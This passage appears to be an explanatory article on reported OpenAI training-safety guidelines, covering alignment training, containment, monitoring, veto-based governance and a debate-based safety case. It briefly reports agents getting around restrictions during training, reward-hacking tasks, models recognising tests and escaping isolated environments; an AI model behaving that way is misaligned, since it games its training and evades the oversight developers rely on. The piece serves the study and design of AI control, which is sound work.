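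The change matters because developers often concentrate their safety checks on the finished model. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation, and agents had been getting around restrictions during training since May. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the new guidelines cover three areas:

- *Alignment training:* developers should find and repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought.
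- *Containment:* developers should use their own models to look for ways out of the isolated environments, and fix what they find.
- *Monitoring:* a live system should detect misaligned actions and alert someone on call. Developers should also keep records that agents can't alter.

A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would make decisions about training runs. Another employee would write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

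These guidelines would be real constraints, and thezvi thinks that following them fully would be far better than current practice, though perhaps not enough. An obvious weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the training run. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside and outside the company.

Even a thorough safety case has to make claims that are very hard to support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows which ones. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the arguments, so that training rewards answers that survive criticism. A developer who relied on this method would have to defend four claims:

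1. Training has come close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The error rate will stay below a set limit during use, as training continues.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Random tests can support the second claim for familiar inputs, but not the third if the inputs change. The fourth depends on both how often the system is wrong and what it can access. At one error in 10,000, a system that only drafts letters for a person to check might easily satisfy it, while an agent that can move money or run code on other people's computers might not.
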